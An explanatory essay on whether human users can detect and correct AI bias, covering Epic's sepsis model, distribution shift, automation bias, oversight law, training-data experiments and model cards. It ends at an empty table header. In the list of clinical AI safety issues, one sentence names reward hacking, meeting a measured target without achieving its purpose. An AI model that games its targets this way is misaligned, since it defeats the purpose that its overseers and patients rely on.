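# Can people detect and correct AI bias in practice?

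## What users of an AI system can and cannot see

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems estimate which hospital patients will fall seriously ill, rank job applicants, score defendants' risk of reoffending and match faces in photographs to names. In many of these uses, a person reads the output before anyone acts on it, and laws and product designs often rely on that person to catch the system's mistakes. AI bias is systematic error that affects one group or kind of case more than others. Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, explain that bias distorts results systematically, whereas random error may distort a single result but balances out on average. The word is also used more loosely. Emory and Grossman (2026), in *A Primer on the Different Meanings of AI 'Bias' for Legal Practice*, point out that autocorrect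 would be useless without a tendency to prefer "the" to "teh".

The developer builds the AI system, the deployer is the organisation that puts it to use, such as a hospital or a police force, and the user is the person who reads its output and acts on it. They usually work in different places and know different things about it.

### One score, from training data to screen

Sepsis is an extreme response to infection that damages the organs. It is a leading cause of death among hospital patients in the United States, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released a model to predict sepsis, and it released a revised version in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports Epic's own figures for August 2025, when 95 health care organisations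 with a total of 731 hospitals used the revised version and more than 100 organisations still used the original.

To build a model of this kind, a developer collects past patients' records and labels each one by whether the patient developed sepsis. A computer then adjusts the numbers in a formula until it gives high scores to patients labeled as having developed sepsis and low scores to the rest. In the 2022 version, the formula is a long series of small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. All four health systems in the study by Wong and colleagues fine-tuned the model before switching it on, adjusting its numbers again using records of their own past patients. The software then scored every emergency and admitted patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes and alerted staff when a score exceeded the hospital's threshold.

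The same score can mean different things at different hospitals. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the alert threshold had to be 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. At those thresholds, a patient who scored 30 would trigger an alert in Michigan but not in Atlanta. Of the patients above the threshold, 13% developed sepsis in Michigan and 26% at Oregon Health & Science University. The usual measure of accuracy, the area under the curve (AUC), also varied, from 0.82 in Michigan to 0.92 at MetroHealth, a hospital in Cleveland. The AUC is the chance that a patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than one who does not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The model did worse at the two specialist centres, where sepsis was more common and tended to begin later in the stay.

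A doctor on the ward sees little of this.

| | Developer | Hospital (deployer) | Doctor (user) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Knows where the records came from and whom they leave out | Knows its own records, and whatever the developer discloses about the rest | Usually knows nothing of them |
| Meaning of the label | Chose the definition of sepsis | Can ask, or read the documentation | Often assumes it matches the bedside diagnosis |
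| Test results | Has its own | Has local results if it ran a test | Has what the hospital passes on |
| Alert threshold | Can advise on it | Sets it | Sees only whether an alert appears |
| What later happened to patients | Depends on hospitals for the data | Holds the records of all of them | Remembers some of their own |
| The patient in the bed | Sees nothing | Holds the record | Can examine the patient and ask questions |

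The bottom row gives the reason for involving a doctor. The rows above it cover the gaps and skews in the system's training data and testing, which determine where it will be unreliable.

Disclosure can give users some of the information they lack, though perhaps less than one would hope. Since January 2025, US rules have required vendors of certified health record software to give users 31 facts about each predictive tool, including who paid for it, what data went into it, how well it performed in validation and what its known limits are. The California Attorney General's Office (2026) likened this "model card" to a nutrition label. The federal health technology office, ONC, has now removed the requirement in a deregulatory rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), and vendors' duty ends on 28 December 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label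 comes off?* (2026), one of ONC's reasons was that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care. Some people who commented on the proposal replied that the real readers were the hospital's procurement, governance and safety teams. Both claims are plausible. If both are true, doctors were working without knowing the limits of a tool's training, even though the law required vendors to make a description of them available.

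Hospitals know more, but how much they know varies. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, report that 71% of US hospitals in their 2024 survey used predictive AI inside their record system. Of those hospitals, 80% got at least some of it from the company that supplied their records software. Among hospitals with such tools, 57% had checked all or most of them for bias, 17% had checked some or a few, and 21% answered that they did not know. The person who filled in the form was typically the chief information officer, who should be well placed to find out. Developers' test results can also be hard to find. Epic's own tests of its revised sepsis model gave AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites, but the source Wong and colleagues cite for these results is a Microsoft Teams meeting.

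### How bias gets in

The most familiar source of bias is a training set that leaves people out. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, a review of skin imaging, reports that when Daneshjou and colleagues tested dermatology models on a diverse set of images with laboratory-confirmed diagnoses, the models performed worse on darker skin and on uncommon diseases. Further training aimed at the gap reduced it.

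A developer can also train a model on the wrong quantity. Obermeyer and colleagues found the best-known case, which *The Perceived Roles of AI in Clinical Practice*, a survey of 941 academic physicians, also describes. A widely used algorithm assigned patients a risk level using their health care costs as a stand-in for illness, so its ranking could be unfair even if it predicted costs perfectly. Black patients were much sicker than white patients at the same risk level, and so were less likely to get the extra care that a high risk level brought.

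In other cases the developer chooses the right quantity to predict but labels it wrongly. For the first Epic model, the developer counted cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis, and dated onset from when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, a Michigan physician who led a re-test of the model, objected in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that hospitals bill in different ways and that clinicians miss cases. Singh's team used a definition closer to the one federal agencies use, and dropped scores that came after a clinician had already acted. They found an AUC of 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 on Epic's information sheet. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83 across outside tests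 of that first version. The two sides disagreed about what counts as sepsis and when it starts; Singh did not accuse Epic of a faulty analysis. A doctor could not have learned of this disagreement from the score. If clinicians recognise sepsis later in one group of patients than in another, a model trained on the time of recognition will reproduce the delay.

The remaining route to bias is applying the model to a different population. The training data, target and labels may all be sound for the patients the developer had in mind, but problems arise when the hospital uses the model on others.

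### Distribution shift, and why the score stays confident

Distribution shift is a mismatch between the cases in a system's training data and the cases it is used on. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (Challen, Denny and colleagues, 2019) mentions an eye-scan system that worked well on images from one scanner but not on those from another, and a kidney-injury model whose false alarms increased as the condition became less common. In a 2019 skin-image competition, the best algorithm's balanced accuracy (its average across diagnoses, so that common ones do not dominate) fell from 82.0% on familiar data to 58.8% on images chosen to look more like ordinary practice. In a review cited by *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, 81% of 86 radiology algorithms were less accurate on outside data, and nearly a quarter of the 86 lost at least 0.1 of AUC.

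A model often gives confident scores to patients unlike those it was trained on. It returns a number for any input in the right format. A decision tree sends each patient down a branch and assigns the value it fitted to the training patients who ended up there, even if the new patient has little else in common with them. Many other models draw a boundary between "ill" and "well" and give more extreme scores to cases further from it, and a very unusual case can be far from the boundary. Neither calculation measures how unusual the input is, so a developer has to add that measure separately.

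Challen and colleagues recommend that systems decline to give a prediction when confidence is low, information is missing or the case looks unlike the training data. The revised Epic model has a crude rule of this type. Its scores are erratic in the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so Epic advises discarding them. This excluded between 9.8% and 30.1% of sepsis cases at the four health systems from the evaluation, because they had no usable score before the illness set in. A doctor who does not know the rule could find the absence of an alert in that hour reassuring.

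Some shifts in patient data are hard to see, even for people looking for them. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* simulated changes in image quality and in patients' other illnesses, and the AI's performance fell considerably. Hospitals may not routinely record either while a tool is in use. In *Emerging Safety Issues in Artificial Intelligence*, Challen (2019) asks how clinicians can be confident that a system suits a given patient "without in-depth knowledge of the whole training process". This question leads into a wider argument that users cannot compensate for an AI's faults.

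### Automation bias, oversight and override

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and stop looking for evidence against it. In an error of commission, the user acts on wrong advice, as when a doctor responds to a sepsis alert by starting antibiotics for a patient who has no infection. In an error of omission, the user fails to act because the system gave no alert, and a patient with early sepsis goes untreated for longer. Challen and colleagues cite reports that the effect is strongest when the output is "normal", which makes omission the more worrying error in screening. They add that people are least likely to catch errors when the system has generally been reliable, when they are juggling several tasks and when their shift is nearly over.

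At the threshold that Wong and colleagues used for comparison, four in ten of the patients who developed sepsis had not triggered an alert from the sepsis model beforehand. Roughly three-quarters or more of the patients who did trigger an alert never developed sepsis. A doctor therefore has to discount most alerts without being reassured when there is none, and getting used to discounting alerts does not obviously help a doctor stay wary in their absence.

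Human oversight means that a person can review, change or stop an AI system's output before or after it takes effect. European Union law requires it for some systems. Users override an AI when they depart from its recommendation. Medicare, the US public health insurer for older people, is piloting AI that helps decide in advance whether to pay for a treatment. Nonalgorithmic reports that in Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and that the approval rate was 84% after human clinical review. Reviewers therefore overrode the AI in more than half of the cases it had not approved. They were willing to disagree with it, but these figures don't establish whether they were right to, since users can override correct recommendations as easily as wrong ones.

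### Detecting a pattern and correcting a case

We might want a person who oversees an AI system to correct a case, which means noticing that one output is wrong and changing it, or to detect a pattern, which means noticing that the system errs more for one group than for another. A doctor who knows that a patient's racing heart comes from a panic attack can dismiss a sepsis alert without knowing how the model treats other patients.

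In April 2020, nurses at the University of Michigan reported that the first Epic sepsis model was alerting too often, and the hospital paused it. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the weeks before and after each hospital's first COVID-19 case. The share of patients who triggered an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%, and the number of alerts per day rose by 43%, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The nurses had noticed a real increase, but neither they nor the study, which did not measure accuracy, showed that any particular alert was false. Many of the extra alerts may have been justified, because hospitals had cancelled routine surgery and the remaining patients were sicker.

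The nurses were also noticing a change in volume, which was obvious to anyone on the ward. A gap between groups is much harder to notice. Suppose that a model catches 60% of sepsis cases in most patients but only 50% in a minority who make up a quarter of the cases. At the 3.3% sepsis rate in the four-system study, a doctor who sees 1,000 patients a year will see about 33 with sepsis, about eight of them from the minority group. The model will miss four of those eight, instead of the three it would have missed without the bias. Nobody could distinguish one extra miss from bad luck. By the usual statistical standards, it takes nearly 400 sepsis cases in each group to distinguish a 50% catch rate from a 60% one, and this doctor would need about 50 years to see that many in the minority group.

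A hospital or a research team can pool cases. Wong, Currey and colleagues had data on 7,401 encounters with sepsis, and their audit by age, sex, race and ethnicity found no major differences in performance that those characteristics explained on their own. That is fairly reassuring, but the audit compared AUCs, which measure how well the model ranks patients within a group. Even when AUCs are equal, a single alert threshold can miss more cases in one group than in another. The researchers also counted a patient as septic only if a clinician had ordered cultures and antibiotics, so the audit would not count unrecognised, untreated sepsis as a missed case.

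## The argument that users cannot make up for an AI's faults, and the replies

Pooled records can reveal a gap between groups that no single doctor could see. Several writers go further and argue that the person who reads an AI's output is badly placed to catch its faults in general. They come from industrial psychology, clinical safety, negligence law and the study of government algorithms. Put together, their argument has five premises:

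1. Users lack information about how the developer trained and tested the system.
2. Bias shows in many decisions, not in one, and users see one case at a time.
3. Models fail without warning.
4. A system that is usually right makes people less watchful.
5. Workload and targets discourage people from overriding it.

The conclusion is that organisations should not count on users to make up for an AI system's faults. A few observant users do not refute this, because the claim is about what people do reliably. Premises 1 and 2 are about why bias is hard to detect, premises 3 and 4 apply to errors of any kind, and premise 5 is about acting on an error after noticing it. Because the premises cover different problems, a reply that defeats one of them weakens the argument but does not refute it.

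### Where the premises come from

The oldest of these works, Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), is about factories and aircraft. Bainbridge observed that engineers automated whatever they could and left the operator with two jobs that people do badly, watching the machine and taking over when it failed. Vigilance studies had found that even highly motivated people can keep their attention on a display where very little happens for only about half an hour. Requiring operators to keep a log was a classic remedy, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Operators also lose skills they do not use, so whoever takes over in an emergency is out of practice just when the process is behaving strangely. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, because their operators get the least practice.

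Bainbridge is a source for premise 3 as well as premise 4. An automatic controller compensates for a developing fault, which can keep the readings normal until the fault is beyond control. Bainbridge therefore recommended that automatic systems "should fail obviously". A harder problem is that the plant's owners installed the computer because it made better decisions than the operator, and then gave the operator what Bainbridge called the "impossible task" of checking those decisions.

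Challen and colleagues listed eleven safety issues for AI in medicine, ordered by how soon they expected each to arise. The seven they expected soonest are below, each with a reason a clinician might miss it.

| Safety issue | What goes wrong | Why a clinician might miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Distributional shift | Patients differ from those in the training data | The score looks as confident as before |
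| Insensitivity to impact | The developer aimed for accuracy alone, so a missed cancer counts no more than a false alarm | Overall accuracy looks good |
| Black box decision-making | Nobody can inspect how the system reached its output | Errors become apparent only after long use |
| Unsafe failure mode | The system gives a prediction despite missing data or low confidence | Nothing on the screen shows the problem |
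| Automation complacency | A busy clinician stops considering alternatives | The system agrees with the clinician's first idea |
| Reinforcement of outmoded practice | The system cannot adapt after regulators withdraw a drug | Clinicians who know of the withdrawal may well notice |
| Self-fulfilling prediction | Cancer patients with a poor predicted outcome get palliative instead of curative treatment | The patients do badly, as predicted |

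The other four concern systems that act on their own or keep learning while in use: harmful side effects of a narrow goal, reward hacking (meeting the measured target without achieving its purpose), dangerous experiments, and a need for more monitoring than staff can provide. In 2019, Challen and colleagues considered these theoretical in medicine.

Self-fulfilling predictions are an especially difficult problem for users. Outcome feedback, or learning afterwards whether a decision was right, is normally the best way to discover an error, but here it makes a wrong prediction look correct. Challen and colleagues also wrote questions for safety professionals and developers to ask about a system, such as whether anyone has tested it in diverse locations and populations, but a doctor on a night shift could not answer most of them.

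*Negligence and AI's Human Users* (Selbst 2020) makes much of the case for premises 1 and 2. Some AI systems do what people can already do, such as recognising a dog or a bus in a picture, and anyone can see when they are wrong. Others look for patterns that people cannot see. If one of these suggests a rare diagnosis that the doctor had missed, the doctor must accept or reject it "almost as an article of faith". Companies also keep their data and test results secret, which makes the output harder to judge. A tool may also be less reliable for women than for men, but either way the doctor just enters the scans and reads the result.

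Premise 5 has the least support. Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, name workload as one influence on whether clinicians follow a recommendation, but they do not measure it. Selbst cites a warning that prescribing software can produce so many alerts that doctors begin to ignore them, while keeping a record that could count against a doctor who ignored the wrong one. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, mentions agencies that require a written justification and a supervisor's approval for any override. Such rules may prevent careless overrides, but they also make agreeing with the algorithm quicker than overriding it, which matters to anyone with a target number of cases to clear.

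### How many cases it takes to see a gap

Premise 2 is the easiest to put into numbers. Suppose that a diagnostic tool misses 10% of cases of a disease in one group of patients and 20% in another. The number of confirmed cases needed in each group to tell these rates apart is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.1 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8] / 0.1² ≈ 196

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so the test would wrongly report a gap one time in twenty if the two rates were equal. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, which means the test would find a real gap of this size four times out of five. The square brackets contain the chance variation in each group, and the 0.1 underneath is the gap itself.

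A doctor who learns one such outcome per group each week would need 196 weeks, or nearly four years. Fifty doctors who pooled their records would need about a month.

Because the formula squares the gap, small gaps are much harder to find. Telling 10% from 15% takes about 680 cases per group, or 13 years for the lone doctor. A doctor who doesn't know which groups to compare also needs more cases. With 29 comparisons, some gaps will appear by chance, and the usual correction (dividing the 5% significance threshold by 29) roughly doubles the 196 cases needed per group.

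In practice, a doctor would do worse than these figures suggest. The figures depend on the doctor keeping a careful tally, learning about missed cases as readily as caught ones, and using a tool that stays the same. But a patient with a missed diagnosis may go to another hospital, and the developer could easily release a new version within four years.

### What the argument means for law and policy

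Negligence law makes people pay for harm that they could have prevented by taking reasonable care. Selbst argues that this rule does not work if a user cannot tell at the time that an AI's output is wrong, because no amount of care would have prevented the harm. A court could hold users liable for every AI error, which would no longer be negligence, or for almost none, which would leave injured people without compensation. Selbst thinks courts are unlikely to choose the first. A doctor who followed an obviously absurd recommendation would still be at fault.

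Green criticizes public policy on human oversight of government algorithms, drawing on a survey of 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stressed human discretion, and seven asked for "meaningful" human input. An agency can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by adding a person who approves everything. Requirements for discretion or meaningful input are more demanding, but Green found that most research casts doubt on them too. People judge the quality of algorithmic advice poorly and tend to override it in the wrong cases, and training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it.

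Green also objects that oversight policies make bad systems easier to adopt. Austria's public employment service praised its algorithm for objectivity and precision, then answered critics by calling it a mere "second opinion". If something goes wrong, the blame falls on the caseworker, who did not choose the system or its design. Green finds similar confusion in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consult a reoffending score in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion, and it upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But there is no reason to use a score that may only accompany decisions judges would have reached anyway.

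Green would instead require agencies to justify an algorithm in writing before they adopt it, with evidence that the planned human oversight works, and to submit that justification for public review and approval. Green accepts that better design might improve oversight, for instance by having people make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion, but calls how much it could help an open empirical question. Green therefore doesn't rule out effective oversight, but places the burden of proof on those who rely on it.

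### Reply: users know the individual case

Users often have facts that the software lacks. Habli and colleagues discuss AI Clinician, an experimental system from Imperial College London that recommends doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs for patients with sepsis. It uses 48 items from the electronic record, but some fluid losses are never recorded. The system might recommend more fluid when a clinician can see that the patient already has too much. A clinician might also dismiss a bizarre blood result as a laboratory error.

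This reply is an objection to premise 1. Users may know little about the training data, but they know more about the patient, and that may be what matters. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), a response to Bainbridge, makes the related but broader claim that variability in how people perform is an indispensable asset, although designers tend to treat it as a liability.

In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) devised a test of whether experts use information that an algorithm lacks. They applied it to emergency doctors deciding whether to admit patients with acute bleeding in the gut, for whom a standard risk score uses nine inputs. The test pairs patients whose inputs are nearly the same, then repeatedly swaps the doctors' decisions at random within each pair. If the doctors knew nothing beyond the nine inputs, the swapped decisions should fit what happened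 to the patients about as well as the real ones. The real decisions fitted better, which is strong evidence that the doctors were using information not included in the score.

Yet the score was arguably more accurate than the doctors. Both can be true, because a doctor can notice something important that the score omits and still weigh everything else less consistently than the score does. People are also influenced by things that are irrelevant to the decision. Alur and colleagues mention a study that found Louisiana judges gave longer juvenile sentences after the state university's football team lost unexpectedly.

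The reply therefore shows that users can have useful knowledge, but not that they know when it should outweigh the score. To find that out, researchers would have to compare the results of overrides with what would have happened if users had followed the AI. Green cites mixed evidence. Child-protection staff in one Pennsylvania county overrode many of a screening tool's errors, but judges' overrides often made matters worse.

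### Reply: correcting a case does not require knowing the pattern

If a reviewer corrects every wrong output, the final decisions are free of the bias even if the reviewer never learns of it. On this view, premise 2 is true but irrelevant, and the 196 cases matter to an auditor rather than to a doctor.

In practice, reviewers catch only some errors, and the effect on the gap between groups depends on which ones they catch. If doctors catch half of the misses in both groups when using the tool that misses 10% of cases in one group and 20% in the other, the miss rates fall to 5% and 10%. Both groups are better off and the gap halves, although one group still has twice the miss rate of the other. If doctors catch half of the misses in the first group but only 30% in the second, the rates fall to 5% and 14%, and the gap narrows only from 10 percentage points to 9. This could easily happen where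 doctors and developers share a blind spot, such as too little experience of a disease on darker skin.

Checking an AI's advice also takes time. Habli and colleagues describe a dilemma for clinicians, who can either form an independent opinion on every case, in which case the AI adds little, or accept its advice blindly. That is a little too stark, since a clinician could check some cases thoroughly and accept the AI's advice on others. Knowing the pattern of the AI's errors would help in choosing which cases to check. A doctor who knew that the tool missed twice as many cases in one group would spend the extra time on patients in that group.

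The reply works best for tasks that people can do quickly and well unaided, as in Selbst's examples of dogs and buses. An experiment could test it on other tasks by giving users a known mix of correct and incorrect outputs and counting, for each group of cases, how many errors they fix and how many correct outputs they make wrong.

### Reply: many users together see what one cannot

The sample-size calculation also gives a reply to premise 2, since fifty doctors need only a month. In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) worked out what the idea can achieve when the only data are incoming complaints. Their method compares a group's share of reports with its share of users. If young men are 10% of users and the threshold is a factor of two, the method flags them once there is strong evidence that they account for more than 20% of reports. It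 updates after every report and corrects for the number of groups tested.

They tried it on US reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. With 29 groups defined by age and sex, the method would have flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 34 to 111 reports, depending on the version of the test and the threshold. The number of reports needed was reached between 22 February and 20 April 2021. Later studies confirmed that young men were the worst-affected group.

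But groups may differ in how readily they report harm. Dai and colleagues show that if a group's share of reports is at least β times its share of users, and it files at most b times as many reports per harm as the average, then its true risk is at least β/b times the average. For example, a group that has 1.75 times its expected share of reports and over-reports by no more than 25% has at least 1.4 times the average risk. Under-reporting can hide harm. If a group suffers twice the average harm but reports it half as readily, it will have exactly its expected share of reports, so the method will not detect its higher risk.

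Myocarditis was a favourable case for detection because patients knew they were ill, the law required manufacturers and health professionals to report, and analysts already knew from published case studies which illness to look for. A rejected job applicant has no comparable symptom. The vaccine was also the same everywhere, whereas an AI tool may differ between sites. Selbst suggests a public repository of AI failures and prizes for finding them, but warns that errors may not form a common pattern if each site's version has learned from local data.

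Pooling nevertheless makes premise 2 false as a claim about users collectively, and members of the public have found real biases by comparing experiences. It does not help a user who works alone, or one whose employer keeps no records of outcomes. It is still unclear how many of the gaps that a full audit finds would have been revealed by complaints in ordinary use, and how much sooner.

### Reply: unaided people are biased too

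Even if all five premises are true, a user who never notices an AI's bias might still make fairer decisions with the AI than without it. Doctors, judges and caseworkers made biased decisions long before they had software, and Challen and colleagues themselves end by saying that poor decisions will happen with or without AI. Green cites research in which algorithms made some policy-relevant predictions more accurately and more fairly than public servants.

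That is a good reason to compare an AI-assisted doctor with an unassisted one instead of with a perfect one. But the comparison has to be made separately for each group. Selbst imagines a diagnostic tool that improves detection of a disease slightly in women and a lot in men. Diagnosis doesn't get worse on average for either sex, but the gap between them widens. Before the tool, a woman whose doctor carelessly missed the disease could sue. Afterwards, the disease is still missed in roughly as many women, but their doctors were not negligent because they followed a tool that was safer overall. Women therefore lose compensation in exchange for only slightly better detection.

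A widely used model can also repeat the same error in hundreds of hospitals, whereas individual doctors' biases differ and a patient can seek a second opinion. But auditing one model is much easier than auditing thousands of doctors.

A trial could test whether this reply holds for a given system by randomly assigning cases to people with and without the AI and reporting the results by group. A favourable result would support using the AI, but it would not show that the user works as a safeguard, because the improvement might come entirely from the model.

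### Reply: developers do not know all the limits either

Premise 1 suggests that someone else has the information users lack. Habli and colleagues doubt this. They write that everyone involved, "particularly the developers and the clinicians", only partly understands what a clinical AI system is meant to do, because nobody can specify every situation on a ward in advance. If so, some faults will appear only in use, and users may be the first to see them.

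Selbst recounts a case in which medical knowledge exposed a fault that accuracy figures would not have shown. Caruana and colleagues built a model to predict deaths from pneumonia, in a form that people could inspect, and found that it rated patients with asthma as lower risk. The pattern in the data was real, probably because patients with asthma noticed breathing trouble sooner and got emergency treatment, so fewer of them died. Any doctor could see that treating them as low risk would be dangerous. But Selbst points out that doctors could recognize the fault only because the link between asthma and pneumonia is intuitive. If the model had linked pneumonia to skin cancer, they would not have known how to interpret it.

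The developers' ignorance does not make users better informed, so premise 1 survives in a modified form. Some of the information users lack exists but does not reach them, and some does not exist yet. The remedy depends on how much of each there is. To estimate this, one could check how many of the faults that emerged after a system's release already appeared in the developer's files. If most did, disclosure could help, provided that people can use what they are told. Researchers could test this directly by showing people a system's training data and seeing whether they notice what is wrong with it.

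## What happens when people are shown the training data

Users may overlook bias because they cannot see what a system learned from. *Racial Bias in AI Training Data* (2025), a paper in *Media Psychology* by Cheng Chen of Oregon State University and Eunchae Jang and S. Shyam Sundar of Penn State, tested whether showing them the training data helps. Its three online experiments had 769 participants in total and used 12 versions of a prototype system for identifying emotions in photographs of faces. Participants saw examples of the labeled images that had supposedly trained the system. In the most extreme versions, all the happy faces were of one race and all the unhappy faces were of another.

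A real system trained on such images could easily become biased. If every happy face in the data is white, skin colour predicts the label "happy" as well as a smile does, and the system may classify a smiling Black person as sad. If the data contains no Black faces at all, the developer has never fitted the system to them, and its errors on those faces could go in any direction.

### What participants missed

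Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data* describes the three designs.

| Experiment | Training images | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Happy faces mostly white, sad faces mostly Black | Several races, majority white |
| 2 | Some races missing, for example only white faces in both categories | Several races, majority white |
| 3 | Five versions: happy white and sad Black, happy Black and sad white, all white, all Black, or no link between race and emotion | Equal numbers of Black and white people |

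Some participants also saw the system classify faces, for instance getting white faces right and Black faces wrong. The researchers then asked participants whether the system treated every racial group equally. In all three experiments, most participants noticed no bias. Those who did were mostly reacting to the system's performance, not its training data. Sundar was surprised that people missed the link between race and emotion "even when it was staring them in the face".

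The question about equal treatment leaves some doubt about where people went wrong. They may not have noticed the skew, as Sundar believes, or they may have noticed it without realising that it would affect the system. A caption giving the number of faces of each race would help people who had overlooked the skew, but people who had noticed it would need an explanation of why it matters. *Is this AI trained on Credible Data?* (Chen and Sundar, 2023) offers some support for captions, citing a study by Anik and Bunt in which showing users the demographics of training data helped them identify biases.

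In the third experiment, Black participants were more likely than white participants to identify the bias, but often only when the unhappy faces were Black. An insulting association is visible in the pictures, but to spot a missing group, people have to think about who isn't shown. Recruiting reviewers from the affected groups would probably help with some biases, but these results give less reason to expect them to notice omissions, which are common in training data.

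Judging a system by its performance is reasonable, because performance is what affects people and a balanced set of images doesn't guarantee fair results. But users can only judge performance if they know the right answers. Anyone can see whether a face is smiling, but a doctor who reads a sepsis score may not learn for hours or days whether it was right. By then the score has influenced the patient's treatment.

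### Good labels and diverse faces as reassurance

In their 2023 experiment, Chen and Sundar studied a different feature of training data, the accuracy of its labels. They told 430 participants, about 80% of them white, that a system called Emotion Reader had learned from nearly 10,000 faces labeled by volunteers. (There was no AI.) Participants saw a sample in which either all the labels were correct or half were wrong. Some then saw the system classify two white and two Black faces. In the biased version, it got both white faces right and both Black faces wrong.

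People easily distinguished good labels from bad ones, rating the accuracy of the good sample at 6.1 and the bad one at 1.8 on a seven-point scale. People can see a wrong label in a single picture, but they have to compare many pictures to see a racial skew. The difference between correcting a case and detecting a pattern therefore applies to training data as well as to outputs.

Accurate labels made participants think the data more credible, which increased their trust in the system. Among those who saw no results, the system's rating for competence and reliability rose from 3.4 to 5.6 as their opinion of the data went from low to high. Among those who saw the biased results, it stayed near 3.6 whatever they thought of the data. These ratings are what one would want. However, even after seeing the biased results, participants who had seen accurate labels were more willing to follow the system's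 advice, although accurate labels don't show whether the data includes enough Black faces. Their higher opinion of the data accounted for a difference of about one and a half points out of seven.

In Chen and Sundar's study, participants who saw the biased results gave an average of 4.1 when asked whether the system was racially biased, where 4 is the midpoint of the scale. Chen and Sundar conclude that users will form a strong opinion about racial bias after one or two failures, but this average suggests a milder one. A rating near the midpoint seems about right for such a small sample of faces. If a system makes two errors on four faces at random, both will fall on the two Black faces one time in six.

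Signs of diversity can reassure people too. In *Communicating and combating algorithmic bias* (2024), an experiment with 597 people by the same group, information about racial diversity in the training data or among the people who labeled it made participants expect more fairness and trust the system more. The proposed explanation is that people use a mental shortcut and assume, sometimes correctly, that a system with representative data will be fair. But Chen and Sundar mention an earlier study in which users could not tell racially balanced data from imbalanced data. A developer could therefore gain trust by displaying a diverse sample, and few users could tell whether the rest of the data resembled it. Sundar seems aware of this risk and, in Penn State's *Transparent labeling of training data may boost trust in artificial intelligence*, calls for designs that make users think instead of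 persuading them to trust an AI blindly.

### Model cards, datasheets and the US hospital rule

Developers more often disclose training limits in documents than in pictures. A datasheet describes where a dataset came from, what it contains, how people labeled it and what it is unsuitable for. A model card describes a finished model, including its intended use, test results and known limits. These documents are often voluntary. *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that model cards vary widely in how informative and usable they are, and points out that companies generally have an incentive to reveal favourable information and hide the rest.

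US rules required a model card for predictive tools in certified health record software. The card also covered which patients a tool was intended for and how the developer would maintain and monitor it. Developers had to manage the tool's risks as well. Healthcare Finance News' *HHS finalizes interoperability, algorithm transparency final rule* reported that the government wanted clinical users to be able to assess algorithms for fairness, validity and safety. Certified software supported care at more than 96% of hospitals, so the rule could reach nearly all of them.

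The requirement had been in force for only about a year when the federal health technology office, ONC, proposed to abolish it. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*, a law firm's summary, says one reason was a lack of demonstrated clinical utility. This lack is weak evidence against such a new disclosure, although the face experiments give some reason to doubt that busy clinicians would have learned much from descriptions of training data. Nonalgorithmic adds that ONC thought the compliance burden discouraged investment and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal nondiscrimination rule. But many tools inside record software fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices.

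ONC proposed removing 34 of the 60 criteria for certifying health software. The final rule removes only 14, according to Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. The rule still removes model cards, although a large majority of the public comments opposed this. The model cards and developers' duty to manage risks both end in December 2026. After that, hospitals that want the information will have to ask for it. Nonalgorithmic recommends writing the model card's 31 facts into purchase contracts and requiring them again with every model update. A large hospital group can probably insist on this more easily than a small rural hospital. In the European Union, by contrast, the AI Act requires high-risk systems to come with instructions for use.

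### Choosing an AI system with more or less information

A simpler disclosure may be easier to use. Erlei and colleagues gave 330 people 30 yes-or-no questions about whether a skin image showed cancer, whether to approve a loan and whether a hotel review was genuine. Participants could answer each question themselves or delegate it to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Random guessing would be right about half the time, so the experiment exaggerates the harm from choosing a bad system.

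One group of participants saw only the systems' names, and another also saw an accuracy score for each. But a third of the bad systems had a high score, as a real system might if it did well on a standard test and then failed on new kinds of cases. A smaller group of 30 saw both the accuracy score and a rating of data quality, which together were enough to identify every bad system.

The usefulness of an accuracy score depends on how many systems are bad. If three of the ten systems are bad, one of the bad ones and all seven good ones have high scores. A participant who picks a high-scoring system therefore has a one in eight chance of getting a bad one. The table compares people who saw accuracy scores with people who saw only names.

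| Bad systems out of ten | Chance that a high-scoring system is bad | Reduction in the odds of picking a bad system | Extra correct answers per ten questions |
|---|---|---|---|
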